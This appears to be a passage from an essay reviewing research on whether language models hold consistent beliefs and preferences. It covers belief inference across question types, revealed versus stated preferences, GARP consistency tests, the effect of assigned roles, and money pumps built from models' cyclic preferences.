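A model that isn't perfectly consistent may still be easy to predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and others offered a bet.

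The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from one kind of answer put the other answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the method also worked on a kind of question, or an area, that the researchers hadn't used to fit the statistical model.

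This supports a practical version of Bales's third premise, that treating a system as a maximiser helps people predict it. But predictability doesn't protect an agent from loss. A theory that correctly predicts 90% of the agent's choices is useful to an observer, but a dealer could still exploit the agent in the other 10%.

The source of the preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions substantially better than the preferences it states. The outcome comparisons in *Utility Engineering* are stated preferences, since the model's answers have no consequences. According to *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), studies that elicit preferences usually don't test whether those preferences explain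 what a model does in different strategic settings.

### From separate answers to a series of trades

A violation shows that no utility function of the tested kind fits the answers, provided they all come from one agent with fixed preferences. A language model may not meet that condition, since it can answer as a doctor in one conversation and a stockbroker in another. Andrews therefore recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a test. One could also redescribe the options until a utility function fits, but the function would then no longer predict anything.

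A model that satisfies GARP can't fail any other test of whether a utility function fits the same purchases, because GARP is both necessary and sufficient for such a fit. A new purchase or a change of role could still create a contradiction. In a study that Andrews cites, telling models to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made them satisfy GARP substantially less often.

Almost all these tests use separate questions, whereas the guarantees about money pumps concern an agent that makes a series of choices. Chadwick and colleagues used models' cyclic preferences to construct money pumps in 2025, but these work only if the model accepts every trade when the offers come one after another. An agent that can see its earlier trades might notice the cycle and refuse the last one. It might also become less consistent as irrelevant remarks accumulate in its record. To find out, researchers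 would have to give an agent something of value, let it trade over many steps, and compare its final holdings with what it could have kept.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models by giving them a sequence of observations and asking them to report how risky the situation seemed and then decide what to do. Most of the models reached similar decisions when the researchers repeated the same sequence. But repeatability alone doesn't protect an agent from a money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences could give the same answers every time, and a dealer would find her easier to exploit than someone who sometimes changed her mind.
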